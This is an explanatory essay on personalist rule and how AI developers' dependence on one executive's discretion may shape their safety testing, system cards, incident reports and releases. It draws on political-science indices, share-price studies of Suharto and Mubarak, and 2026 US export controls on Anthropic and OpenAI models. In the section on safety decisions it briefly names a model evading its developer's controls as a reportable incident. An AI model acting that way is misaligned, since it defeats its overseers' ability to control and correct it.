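# How dependence on a personalist executive affects AI developers' safety decisions and disclosure

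## Personalist executives and the safety decisions AI developers make

A personalist executive is a head of government whose own discretion, more than any rule or institution, determines policy, appointments and who is punished for displeasing the government. AI developers, the companies that build AI models, decide which dangers to test for, what to tell the public about the results and whether to release a model. A personalist executive may affect these decisions when a developer needs something the executive can refuse, such as a contract, a licence or protection from a lawsuit. Political scientists have studied personalist rule for decades, mainly in dictatorships. They began to measure it in elected governments only recently, and whether the concept applies to the United States since January 2025 is disputed.

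### The definition and its eight indicators

The usual definition of personalism, from the political scientists Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, is the degree to which a ruler holds "personal discretion and control over the key levers of power". *Personalism in Dictatorships*, by Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, adopts it word for word. A leader who scores high is no longer constrained by the bodies that can block a decision in other dictatorships, chiefly the military high command and the ruling party's executive committee.

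Geddes and her co-authors looked for signs of this that an outsider could observe, and settled on eight. Four concern the party and civilian office:

- the leader makes access to office depend on personal loyalty;
- the leader created a new support party after taking power;
- the leader controls appointments to the party's executive committee;
- the party has no such committee, or has one that merely approves what the leader has decided.

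The other four concern the security services:

- the leader personally controls the security apparatus;
- the leader promotes loyal officers, or forces officers from other groups to retire;
- the leader creates a paramilitary unit, a presidential guard or a new security force loyal to the leader;
- the leader imprisons or kills officers from other groups without a fair trial.

A statistical model, of the kind used to infer ability from test answers, combines the eight codings into one score between 0 and 1 for each dictator in each year.

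The yearly score replaced an older practice of classifying regimes by type. In 1999 Geddes had treated "personalist" as a type of regime alongside military and single-party rule, with one label for a regime's whole life. The political scientist Milan Svolik objected that a fixed label makes it very hard to say when a party dictatorship has become a personalist one. Yearly scores show that change. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda find that personalism rises quickly in a ruler's first years, rises more slowly after about twenty, and tends to reach the army before the party. China shows why tracking such changes matters. The same party has ruled throughout, yet Frantz, in an interview for Democracy Paradox's *Erica Frantz Says Personality Parties are Democracies’ Latest Threat* (2026), sees solid evidence that personalism has risen under Xi Jinping.

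### Authoritarians, populists and strong presidents

A dictatorship need not be personalist. *How Dictatorships Work*, by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, calls a government a dictatorship when citizens do not choose their policymakers in fair, reasonably competitive elections, however much power the leader holds. Turkey after the 1980 coup was an authoritarian government led by a general, Kenan Evren, but it was not personalist in the sense meant here. Evren took power together with the whole high command of a disciplined, professional army. Officers in such an army command troops and can credibly threaten to remove a ruler who stops consulting them, so the ruler has good reason to consult them. Wright's *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule* used data on dozens of features of dictatorships and found that personalism varied independently of the common scales that run from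 democracy to autocracy.

*The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) compares economic growth across regimes using six measures of personalism and eight ways of classifying regimes as autocracies. In every comparison where autocracies grew more slowly than democracies, the personalist autocracies accounted for the gap.

Populism, the politics of a pure people against a corrupt elite, often occurs alongside personalism, as it does with Viktor Orbán of Hungary. But a leader can be personalist without being populist. Macky Sall of Senegal fully controlled his party and tried to dismantle limits on his power, yet Frantz describes him as nearly an anti-populist and his opponent in the race as the populist. Frantz also keeps the terms apart because experts tend to call a leader populist after the leader has already damaged democratic institutions, so the label cannot help predict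 that damage.

A personalist executive is hardest to distinguish from a president who is merely strong. Franklin Roosevelt greatly expanded the powers of the US presidency in a time of crisis, and Frantz supposes that many leaders would like to be personalist if they could. In her view, the difference lies in the leader's party. Roosevelt's was full of politicians whose careers did not depend on him. When he asked Congress in 1937 for the power to add justices to the Supreme Court, the Senate blocked the bill even though his own party dominated the chamber. Still, the difference is one of degree. Frantz told the Kettering Foundation that Barack Obama had a lot of power as president, but far less than Vladimir Putin has in Russia.

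### Measuring personalism in democracies

*Personalism in Democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright, 2021) presents an index for elected leaders covering 1991 to 2020. Half of the list for dictators is of little use here, because elected leaders rarely raise private guards and most bargain over policy with their parties rather than with generals. Eight of the index's ten items therefore record the leader's history with the party before taking office: whether they founded it, how long they had belonged to it, whether they had held national or local posts for it or a position inside it, and whether they had ever held office as an independent. The last two items come from the V-Dem project, which asks country experts to score political systems. One rates how far the party serves one person's will, and the other rates how far the government portrays its leader as extraordinary.

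The model treats personalism as a hidden quantity, θ, and sets the expected answer to each item at g(δ + βθ), where g is a function that fits the item's scale. δ shifts the expected answer up or down that scale, and β measures how sharply the item separates one leader from another. Years of party experience (β = 2.52) and founding one's own party (2.46) separate leaders most sharply, while having held office as an independent does so least (0.54). When any single item is dropped, the scores still correlate with the full version at more than 0.95. Two Venezuelan leaders serve as a check on whether the scores match political reality. Carlos Andrés Pérez, who came from an old established party, scores −1.34, and Hugo Chávez, who founded his own, scores 2.55.

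Higher scores are associated with steep declines in democracy. In the raw data, the probability of such a decline was 7.6 percent under leaders who had created their party and 2.4 percent under leaders whom a party had picked. After adjustment for the state of democracy and the party system that each leader inherited, the yearly risk still roughly doubles, from just over 1 percent at the low end of the scale to about 2.2 percent at the high end. The researchers' explanation is that politicians who owe everything to one person are neither able nor willing to stop that person. *Personalist ruling parties in democracies* (Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and colleagues, 2021) introduced a companion data set that scores ruling parties by how far the leader outweighs other senior figures in controlling them. In the study from this line of work most relevant to companies, *How Personalist Parties Undermine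 State Capacity in Democracies*, Li and Wright (2023) argue that leaders backed by such parties are more likely to undermine impartial administration, which a firm relies on when it reports a fault to a regulator.

The index has gaps, some of them deliberate. Most items cover the period before the leader took office, so researchers can test whether personalism leads to democratic damage without counting the damage twice. As a result, the index barely registers a leader who takes over an existing party while governing. It also doesn't measure repression or how the leader treats courts, the legislature, the press or non-state actors. Companies are non-state actors, so a high score is at best indirect evidence of how a leader deals with them.

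Personalist parties do not always weaken democracy. French President Emmanuel Macron founded a party that shared his initials, and the country's democracy went on much as before. Frantz tentatively attributes this to Macron's choice to give senior posts to people with relevant experience, which most leaders of personalist parties do not do. If so, observers can learn something from a leader's appointments that they cannot learn from how the party began.

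### The dispute over the United States

*Why Trump's control of the Republican Party is bad for democracy*, published in The Conversation in January 2024 by the team behind the index, says that the party closely fits the personalist mould. Donald Trump had switched parties several times and had held no elected office before the presidency, and loyalty to him had become the main qualification for candidates. Moynihan's *Trump personalism and US administrative capacity* also treated Trump as a personalist politician before his second term began.

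The index's two most informative items give conflicting evidence about Trump. He did not found the Republican Party, but his record on the other item, party experience, points towards personalism. Frantz addresses this by dating his takeover of the party to after the attack on the Capitol of January 6, 2021. In *The Rise of Personalist Leaders Is Fueling Unpredictable Global Conflict*, she told Gultasli in November 2025 that Trump lacked full control of the party in his first term and gained it as one senior Republican after another accepted his false account of the 2020 election. Her judgement is plausible, but most of the index's items cannot capture the events it is based on, and the published series stops in 2020.

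In *The Most Troubling Aspect of Trump 2.0*, Wright told Gultasli that he saw three markers of personalism in late 2025. Trump controls money, since his own political fund, MAGA Inc., held more than $200 million even though the constitution bars him from another term. He controls nominations, because legislators fear that he will finance a rival in their next primary. He also appoints people who would have no political power without him. Wright worries most about the security forces, especially the immigration enforcement agency ICE, which he describes as a militarised internal force. Frantz adds the removal of senior military officers. Both developments resemble markers of personalism in dictatorships, and Frantz notes that elected leaders do not usually try to take control of the security services until democracy has already ended. Wright concedes that outsiders have little good information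 about what is happening inside the military.

Ratings of American democracy fell sharply over the same period. V-Dem rates countries from 0 to 1 on liberal democracy, which combines fair elections with civil liberties and checks on the executive. The US score fell from 0.75 in 2024 to 0.57 in 2025 (uncertainty range 0.51 to 0.62), placing the country 51st of 179. This was by far the largest one-year fall in US history back to 1789. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes a "rapid and aggressive concentration of powers in the presidency" and calculates that the measure of legislative constraints fell by a third in one year. Election scores held steady, but V-Dem's experts rate many election items only in election years, so the 2025 figures for those items still reflect the 2024 vote. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) study found clear signs of what political scientists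 call executive aggrandizement, the piecemeal dismantling of checks by an elected leader.

Critics on the right reject the V-Dem rating. KEYT reports that some of them call the project "Soros-funded" because George Soros's foundation is one of its many funders. That is a complaint about motive and doesn't show that the scores are wrong. A better objection is that V-Dem rates democracy, which Wright's own work on dictatorships found to be distinct from personalism. The rating is relevant to personalism only through its component scores. Those that fell furthest include oversight of the executive and the rule of law, constraints that a personalist leader lacks.

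When New York Times reporters asked Trump whether he recognised any constraints on his actions, he answered, "My own morality. My own mind" (Ben-Ghiat, 2026). A president's saying this does not make it true, and a good deal still constrains Trump.

Wright and Frantz themselves supply most of the evidence for that. In November 2025, Frantz still called the United States a democracy because the 2024 election was free and fair. Wright saw nothing close to what happened in Turkey, where Recep Tayyip Erdoğan removed about 100,000 civil servants within months in 2016. The federal courts had not been purged, and judges and some Republicans had resisted the president and thrown out some of his Justice Department appointments. States and cities control most police forces, and local officials run elections and count the votes. Investors' fear of an unreliable currency gave the Federal Reserve some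 protection. However, V-Dem's measures of judicial and legislative constraints are both at their lowest in more than a century, according to Pew Research Center.

Congress looks weakest. Wright's example is the vote on releasing government files about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a prominent Trump ally in the House, defied the president, others followed, and Trump gave way. Greene then announced that she would leave Congress rather than face a Trump-backed primary challenger. The episode supports both readings, since the party overruled its leader once, but the member who led the revolt gave up her seat as a result.

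The evidence for personalism is therefore stronger for the Republican Party than for the American state as a whole. The presidency has quickly become more personalist, from a low starting point, but no one has published a second-term personalism score that measures how far it has moved. Companies do not need such a score, because what matters to them is how much of their business one person can give or take away. That can be a great deal even where the courts still function.

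### The decisions at stake

Developers of frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have plenty of such business. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the limit of what anyone has built; California's 2025 law on frontier models sets the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training. Developers make safety decisions at several points in a model's life, and most of these decisions leave wide room for judgement.

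A developer's first safety decisions concern testing. Most leading developers have published a safety framework, which names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and commits the company to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated threshold. The company writes the framework and can rewrite it. It also decides how thoroughly to test for these capabilities. Testers who make a half-hearted attempt to draw out a dangerous capability may miss it, and the model will then appear safer than it is.

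When a developer releases a model, it publishes a system card, which reports the model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards. The developer's staff must decide which results to include, how much detail to give, and whether an awkward finding appears in the summary or deep in an appendix. Even if every sentence in the card is accurate, it can omit the information a regulator would most want.

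Failures also occur after release, or during training before any outsider has seen the model. An incident report is a notice to a public authority, an outside body or the public that a model or its safeguards failed, for example because someone stole the model's files or the model evaded its developer's controls. The developer usually learns of the failure first, and must judge whether it is serious enough to report and how long it can investigate before reporting it.

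Staff may disagree with any of these choices. A company can give them a channel to the board, ignore them, move them to other work or dismiss them. Its contracts can leave them free to talk afterwards or penalize them severely for it. An employee who takes a concern outside the normal chain of command is whistleblowing.

The last decision is who gets access to the model. Developers can release it to everyone on the same day or use a staged release, which starts with a small group and widens access as evidence comes in. OpenAI used a staged release in 2019 for GPT-2, an early text generator, and held back the full version for nine months over fears of misuse. A developer can also withhold a capability from everyone or refuse it to a particular customer, which may be a government.

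Information from these decisions goes to government bodies and private evaluators as well as the public. In the United States, one recipient is CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until autumn 2026, and its reporting line has since changed. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports under state law. Recipients elsewhere include the European Union's AI Office, Britain's AI Security Institute and the Cyberspace Administration of China, with which companies must register AI services offered to the public. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research test models by agreement with the developers. Of the American recipients, only CAISSI belongs to the branch of government that the president heads, so the political risk of sharing the same bad news can depend on which recipient a developer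 sends it to.

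## Dependence on one person's discretion

A firm's dependence is the share of its value or freedom to operate that one person can give or take away at their own discretion. It grows with how much the firm has at stake and how freely that person can decide. A bank may lose its whole business if it breaks the conditions of its licence, but its managers can read those conditions beforehand and a court can hold the regulator to them. The bank is heavily regulated but depends very little on any one person's discretion. An importer may have few rules to obey and still depend almost completely on a ruler who awards import permits to favourites each year.

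Selling to the state doesn't amount to dependence either. A manufacturer that earns most of its revenue from one ministry has reason to worry about the ministry's budget, but if it wins its contracts in open tenders on price and quality, it needn't care what the minister thinks of its chief executive. Lobbying also differs from dependence, which is a position a firm is in rather than something it does. A company that lobbies a legislature and loses still knows what rule it will face, and its competitors will face the same one. Lobbying comes closest to dependence when a company asks for an exception only for itself.

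An outcome depends on one person's discretion if predicting it would have required knowing who was in that person's favour, rather than reading a rule. Many cases fall in between, since legislatures often let officials act on broad grounds such as national security. The person with the discretion doesn't have to be the one who formally makes the decision. A minister whom the head of government can dismiss at any time will usually decide as that leader wishes, if the leader takes an interest.

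### Measuring dependence in Suharto's Indonesia

*Estimating the Value of Political Connections*, by the economist Raymond Fisman (2001), used share prices to estimate what President Suharto's favour was worth to Indonesian firms. Profits are a poor measure because favoured firms may spend their gains on keeping the favour, and people who are good at making friends in government may also be good at running companies. Suharto had ruled for three decades through a highly centralised government. If investors believed that a firm's profits depended on his favour, its shares should have fallen further than other firms' shares whenever investors feared for his health.

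Fisman took his measure of closeness to the president from the Castle Group, a consulting firm in Jakarta. For a business seminar in early 1996, its consultants had used their own judgement to rate the 25 largest Indonesian business groups from 1 to 5 by how much their profits depended on political connections. Groups that belonged to Suharto's children or his old allies scored 5, and those of the Bakrie brothers and Julius Tahija scored 1. The ratings covered 79 companies on the Jakarta stock exchange, and companies with different ratings did not differ systematically in size or debt.

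A search of news archives gave Fisman 484 stories, nearly all of them about six episodes between January 1995 and April 1997 in which rumours about Suharto's health reached the market. For each episode he estimated the equation

R = α + ρ × POL + ε

where R is the percentage return on a company's shares during the episode, POL is the company's score (less one, so that it runs from 0 to 4), α is the expected return of a company that scores 0, and ε is whatever the score does not explain. The coefficient ρ gives the difference in return that goes with one more point on the index. It was negative all six times: −0.58, −0.31, −0.24, −0.95, −0.57 and −0.90. The last three were statistically significant at the 5 percent level or better.

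The −0.95 figure is for the episode of July 4 to 9, 1996. A company at the top of the index scored four points higher than one at the bottom, so its shares lost about 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 percentage points more over those days. To test whether the shares of well-connected companies fall harder on any bad news, Fisman looked at the days after Indonesia floated its currency in August 1997 and the days after large falls on the American market. Returns did not vary with closeness to Suharto in either case.

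A rumour only makes a president's death more likely, so these losses are a fraction of what the connections were worth. To estimate the whole, Fisman pooled the episodes and let ρ vary with how badly the Jakarta market as a whole had taken the news, after subtracting movements it shared with other Asian markets. The result was

ρ = −0.19 + 0.28 × (market return in percent).

He then asked investment bankers in Jakarta how far the market would drop if Suharto died suddenly, and their most common answer was 20 percent. Putting −20 into the equation gives a ρ of about −5.8, so a four-point gap on the index corresponds to a difference of about 23 percentage points. By this estimate, nearly a quarter of the value of the best-connected companies, relative to the least connected, depended on Suharto staying in office.

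That figure depends on assumptions as well as share prices. The 20 percent is a guess by bankers. The calculation also assumes that the relationship stays linear far beyond the data. By the same equation, a coefficient of −0.95 corresponds to a market fall of under 3 percent, and Fisman extends the line to a fall about seven times as large, which he concedes is "quite far out of sample". If investors expected connections to keep some value under the next president, however, the 23 points understate what they were worth.

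Share prices around Suharto's actual fall in May 1998 could not show how much connections to him were worth. Riots, a collapsing currency and an international rescue package were also moving prices, few shares were trading, and investors had expected a change for months. Suharto's successor, B. J. Habibie, was an old associate of his, so the connections may have kept their value.

### After Suharto and after Mubarak

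*Does Democratization Promote Competition?* (Hallward-Driemeier, Kochanova and Rijkers, 2020) uses factory records to follow Indonesian manufacturers from 1993 to 2009, excluding the crisis years of 1997 to 1999. Under Suharto, connected firms received monopoly licences, cheap credit and land, tax breaks and preference in public contracts. Many of these favours went to a single company rather than to its whole industry. For example, a connected firm was more likely than its competitors to get an import licence, and the competitors then became less likely to get the same one.

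While Suharto ruled, his family's firms had market shares 2.8 percentage points higher than those of similar firms. After he fell, this advantage shrank by 1.8 points, or by 1.2 points in a stricter comparison that controls for fixed differences between firms. But the median family firm lost only 0.4 points, and 32 of 83 gained market share. Losing their patron seldom ruined these firms, because they still had their factories and their size, and the new governments remained close to big business.

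President Hosni Mubarak's fall in Egypt in early 2011 provided the event that Fisman lacked. It came largely as a surprise, and the stock exchange closed for nearly two months around it. In *Distressed Whales on the Nile*, Chekir and Diwan (2013) compared share prices before and after, adjusting for each share's usual sensitivity to the market and for losses common to its sector. Connected firms lost between 14.3 and 19.1 percentage points more than others, depending on the period chosen. Connected shares on the market were worth about $30 billion, so Chekir and Diwan put the value of the connections at roughly $4.5 billion. The same firms had earlier lost about 8 points in 2007 and 2.3 in 2010 because of rumours about Mubarak's health.

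The Egyptian list of connected firms is less reliable than the Indonesian one. In March 2012, Chekir and Diwan asked three Cairo brokers which leading companies had received special favours from the state, and kept the 22 that all three named. By then the brokers already knew whose shares had collapsed. Prosecutors had also begun to pursue some of the owners, so part of the loss may reflect expected penalties for past favours rather than the end of the favours.

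In the Egyptian accounts, connected firms took on about $21 billion of the nearly $24 billion rise in debt among the companies studied between 2005 and 2010. Yet Chekir and Diwan found no sign that the connected firms paid less tax than others. A company can depend on the ruler for credit while the tax office treats it like any other firm, and a single score such as the Castle Group's does not show this difference.

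### Where a frontier AI developer is exposed

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in the summer of 2026, so nobody could measure their dependence by Fisman's method. The alternative is to ask who decides on each thing an American developer needs from the government, and whether a court can overrule the decision.

| Channel | Who decides | Whether courts can review it |
|---|---|---|
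| Export licences | The Commerce Secretary, through the Bureau of Industry and Security | Narrowly. Congress exempted most of these decisions from ordinary review, but a plaintiff can argue that Commerce exceeded its powers |
| Procurement | The purchasing agency; for military contracts, the Pentagon | Yes, for unfair awards and exclusions. A court will not normally make an agency buy a product it does not want |
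| Chips | Commerce, for exports and for data centres abroad; the president, for some tariffs | Narrowly for exports; for tariffs, on whether a statute allows them |
| Energy permits | Mostly states, local authorities and utilities; federal agencies for federal land | Generally yes, though cases are slow |
| Investigations | The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general | A judge can narrow a subpoena or dismiss a case, but can rarely stop an inquiry from starting |
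| Stock market listing | The Securities and Exchange Commission | Yes for formal orders, hardly at all for slow handling |

AI developers depend most on one person's discretion for export licences. The Commerce Department can privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that it now needs a licence for some transaction. Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The department doesn't have to hold a public hearing or publish criteria first, and the letter can take effect the same day.

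A favour to another company can also harm a developer. Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* discusses the administration's decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Those chips can strengthen American developers' Chinese competitors. Developers depend less on the president for energy permits, because he controls few of those decisions. Even so, The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that when reporters asked about the administration's treatment of AI companies, a White House spokesperson cited fast-tracked permits for AI infrastructure as evidence of its support.

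Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a June 2026 presidential memorandum that tells national security agencies to make sure no supplier can disable or materially modify an AI system they rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies have good reason to want this term, since soldiers may rely on the system, but it also means that a developer who discovers a dangerous fault may need the government's consent before changing the model. Earlier that year, the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to allow certain military uses.

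The channels affect one another, so the government's power over exports can also affect the price of Anthropic's shares. Anthropic has filed for a stock market listing, and the Securities and Exchange Commission's job is to check what the company tells investors, not to judge whether it deserves to succeed. Bove (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the larger danger is that investors may hesitate to buy shares in a company whose models the government could switch off at any time.

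### The order of June 2, 2026

The second Trump administration began by withdrawing federal oversight of AI. In January 2025 Trump revoked an order by Joe Biden that had set up a scheme for developers to give the Commerce Department the results of safety tests. Officials grew more worried in 2026 as models became better at finding and exploiting flaws in software, with Anthropic's Mythos the leading example. In May the White House drafted an order inviting developers to submit new models for review before release, and asked the leaders of five AI companies to attend the signing.

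The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the executives were already in the air. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) recount in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had telephoned the president that morning without other officials' knowledge. Sacks reportedly warned that voluntary review could become licensing and slow American companies down. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and would not endanger the country's lead over China.

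Frazier and Rozenshtein accept that reasonable people could oppose the draft order, which would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, but they object to how the decision was reached. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's side of the administration wanted the order, more than 60 of Trump's political allies were asking for mandatory tests, and there was no settled process for resolving the disagreement. They write that "policy is also personal", and they expect stable rules to come only from Congress as long as a phone call can change the president's mind.

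Trump signed a revised version on June 2. Under the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at cyber operations to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and may work with the government to choose those partners. Some industry officials had wanted the period cut to 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

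On paper, the order leaves every release decision to the developer. Under section 3(c), nothing in that section authorises mandatory licensing or a requirement for advance clearance. The law firm Jones Walker makes the opposite criticism to Sacks, arguing that an overseer who cannot refuse a release is only an observer. But another clause denies companies any right they could enforce against the government under the order, so a developer that volunteers a model and dislikes what follows cannot sue under it.

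The order also doesn't define "trusted partner" or limit how long a model may be restricted to such partners before its public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* contrasts this with ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency needs authority from Congress, must follow a public procedure and can expect a challenge in court. A voluntary scheme avoids these constraints as long as the companies agree to take part.

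### The export controls of June 12

Ten days later, Commerce used a power that did not require Anthropic's agreement. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, the company received an "is informed" letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, including foreign employees at its own offices in the United States. Mythos 5 was available only to selected users, while Fable 5, which had the same underlying capabilities but more safeguards, was on general sale. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports, citing sources, that the company had 90 minutes to take them down.

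The administration cited national security as its reason. Officials feared that hostile users could bypass Fable's safeguards and reach its underlying capabilities, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Amazon warned Bessent about this because he was already involved in plans for large banks to use Mythos. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said Anthropic had responded recklessly to the problem.

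Anthropic disputed the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It said the demonstration it had seen turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It warned that no developer could meet a standard under which one narrow failure of the safeguards justified a recall. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government had not published its evidence, so outsiders could not tell which side was right about the risk.

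Before the launch, the US government helped test Fable's safeguards, along with Britain's AI Security Institute and private evaluators. Anthropic had no published threshold it could check to see which test result would lead to a recall. The company had said publicly that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected that this process was neither transparent nor grounded in technical facts.

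Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation against helping the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds a factual basis in the public record for fearing that foreign military intelligence would use the models, but no precedent for responding with a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world.

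A harder legal question is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce advised companies that remote access to software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. Fable users receive answers to their questions but never see the files that make up the model. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory might collect enough answers to train a copy. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this argument would succeed, because the export rules already exempt compiled software from the same control even though skilled engineers can sometimes reconstruct its source code.

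Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to have the directive set aside. Commerce lifted the controls a week later. Courts can therefore review such directives in principle, but an order that lasts 18 days may have had its effect before a judge decides whether it was lawful.

### The partial reversal

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On June 26, he exempted "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's own foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, which let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use it again. Fable remained unavailable for another four days without a public explanation. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored both models the next day.

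In the negotiations, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while chief executive Dario Amodei kept his distance, which helped reduce friction, according to anonymous sources in Fortune (2026). Amodei had resisted several of the administration's demands, including a reported request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. A company applying for a licence under a published rule would have less reason to consider which founder should represent it.

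Anthropic also promised to give federal agencies new models to test before release, to assign research teams to the government's security concerns, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for judging how serious a failure of safeguards is. These are sensible safety measures, and Anthropic had favoured mandatory outside testing before the dispute began. In this case, dependence seems to have increased what a developer agreed to show the government. But Anthropic made the agreement with officials who could restore the controls, and other companies could not look up the terms in a regulation.

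### The launch list for OpenAI's Sol

While Anthropic was still negotiating, the White House's cybersecurity and science policy offices asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The administration wanted time to find threats before hostile governments and criminals could use the model. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the US government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. On June 26, OpenAI opened Sol to roughly 20 partners, by The Next Web's count. OpenAI told Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, that it had proposed names and the government had given feedback.

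OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives two reasons for the limited launch. OpenAI said it was acting at the government's request, which it did not want to become the normal procedure, and that it was releasing the model in phases because its tests could not capture every possible misuse. Sol had found flaws in two web browsers but had not produced a complete working attack by itself, so it stayed below the highest danger level in OpenAI's safety framework. The announcement does not show how much of the caution was OpenAI's and how much was the government's.

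The Commerce Department's testing centre then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Sol went on general release on July 9. A source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light". A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

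The official's statement describes the June 2 order correctly. But a week earlier, in a post quoted by GovConWire, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Both statements can be true, because Anthropic was under a licence requirement and OpenAI was not. OpenAI could lawfully refuse the government's request, but less than two weeks before receiving it, the company had seen Commerce force a competitor's models off the market.

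### Security or favour

Critics called the process improvised. One senior AI executive complained to Politico of "a de facto European-style licensing regime". Saif Khan, who had advised the Commerce Department under Biden, blamed a lack of preparation, saying the administration had dismissed the risks for so long that it had not hired the experts to assess them. The Next Web reported both remarks, along with the view of Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, that the security concerns were entirely legitimate but the response was probably an overreaction. Ball was about to join OpenAI, though, and the executive spoke anonymously, as did others in the industry who feared provoking new controls.

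The administration defended itself by saying it was balancing innovation against threats to the United States and its allies. "The Trump administration is collaborating with AI industry leaders," spokesman Kush Desai said in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. The need for speed is a fair argument for discretion. If a model already in public use really could help attackers break into computer networks, officials could not reasonably wait a year for a new regulation.

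Some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic because of its quarrel with the Pentagon. The treatment of OpenAI is evidence against that. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, appeared with Trump at a summit on June 17, yet the White House held back the company's best model nine days later. Both companies had released or were about to release models with strong cyber capabilities, as the security explanation would predict. But OpenAI got a request, while Anthropic got an order with 90 minutes' notice. The government may have favoured OpenAI, or it may have acted differently because customers already had Fable but not Sol. Two cases aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

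The motive matters less than it might seem for measuring dependence, because a firm whose main product an official can take off the market depends on that official even when the official decides well. Commerce also had a more predictable tool. Mayer Brown points out that it could have published the technical features that worried it in a temporary category of the export control list, so that every developer knew where the threshold lay.

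Whether one person held all this discretion is less certain. Trump personally stopped the May order, but Lutnick signed the June letters, Bessent received Amazon's warning, and White House staff made the request to OpenAI. Public accounts do not establish that Trump ordered the export controls or chose the launch partners. He could have overruled any of these officials, because they all serve at his pleasure, but the summer's events are better evidence that developers depended on the executive branch than that he directed each decision himself.

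### The August framework

The June order gave agencies 60 days to design the voluntary review. On August 3, the administration announced that the framework was finished but did not disclose its contents or when companies would begin using it. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had read a draft in late July and sent back edits. A White House official said many more companies were involved in the discussions. Representatives of the three developers were reportedly at the White House on August 4 to discuss the finished framework.

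Before the meeting, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand and four other Democrats wrote to the administration to ask what standard it used to judge whether a model was a security risk, which agencies decided, what law allowed the export orders and what a company could do if it disagreed. A firm would need those answers to predict a decision from a rule. The three developers that had edited the draft presumably knew some of them, while a smaller competitor that had not seen it could only guess. Large companies can benefit from this, as Just Security had argued in June, because those confident of their access to the White House may gain more from influencing an official's discretion than from a law that binds everyone.

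## Self-censorship by firms

A company that depends on one official's goodwill has reason to be careful about what it says in public. Self-censorship means withholding a true and relevant statement for fear of punishment, without being ordered to. For a company, the punishment may be a refused licence, a lost contract or an inspection that finds a violation.

### Other reasons for silence

In ordered censorship, someone in authority tells the speaker, in writing or by telephone, what not to publish. An official who calls a planned interview "unhelpful" has not forbidden it, but a hint like this comes closer to an order the more precisely the official names the statement and the penalty.

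A developer may also refuse to explain how it trained a model because competitors would copy the method. Whom the company hides the information from distinguishes this trade secrecy from self-censorship. A company can usually tell a regulator its trade secrets in confidence, since the regulator doesn't compete with it, so if the company is hiding the information only from the government, competition is not the reason.

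Legal caution can be hard to distinguish from fear of the president. Lawyers tell companies to watch their words before a stock market listing because securities law restricts what they may say to investors. That advice rests on a specific rule and would be the same whether or not the president liked the company. If the advice depends on the president's favour, a company that follows it is censoring itself, even if the advice comes from a lawyer. Vague laws that officials can enforce selectively make this kind of self-censorship common.

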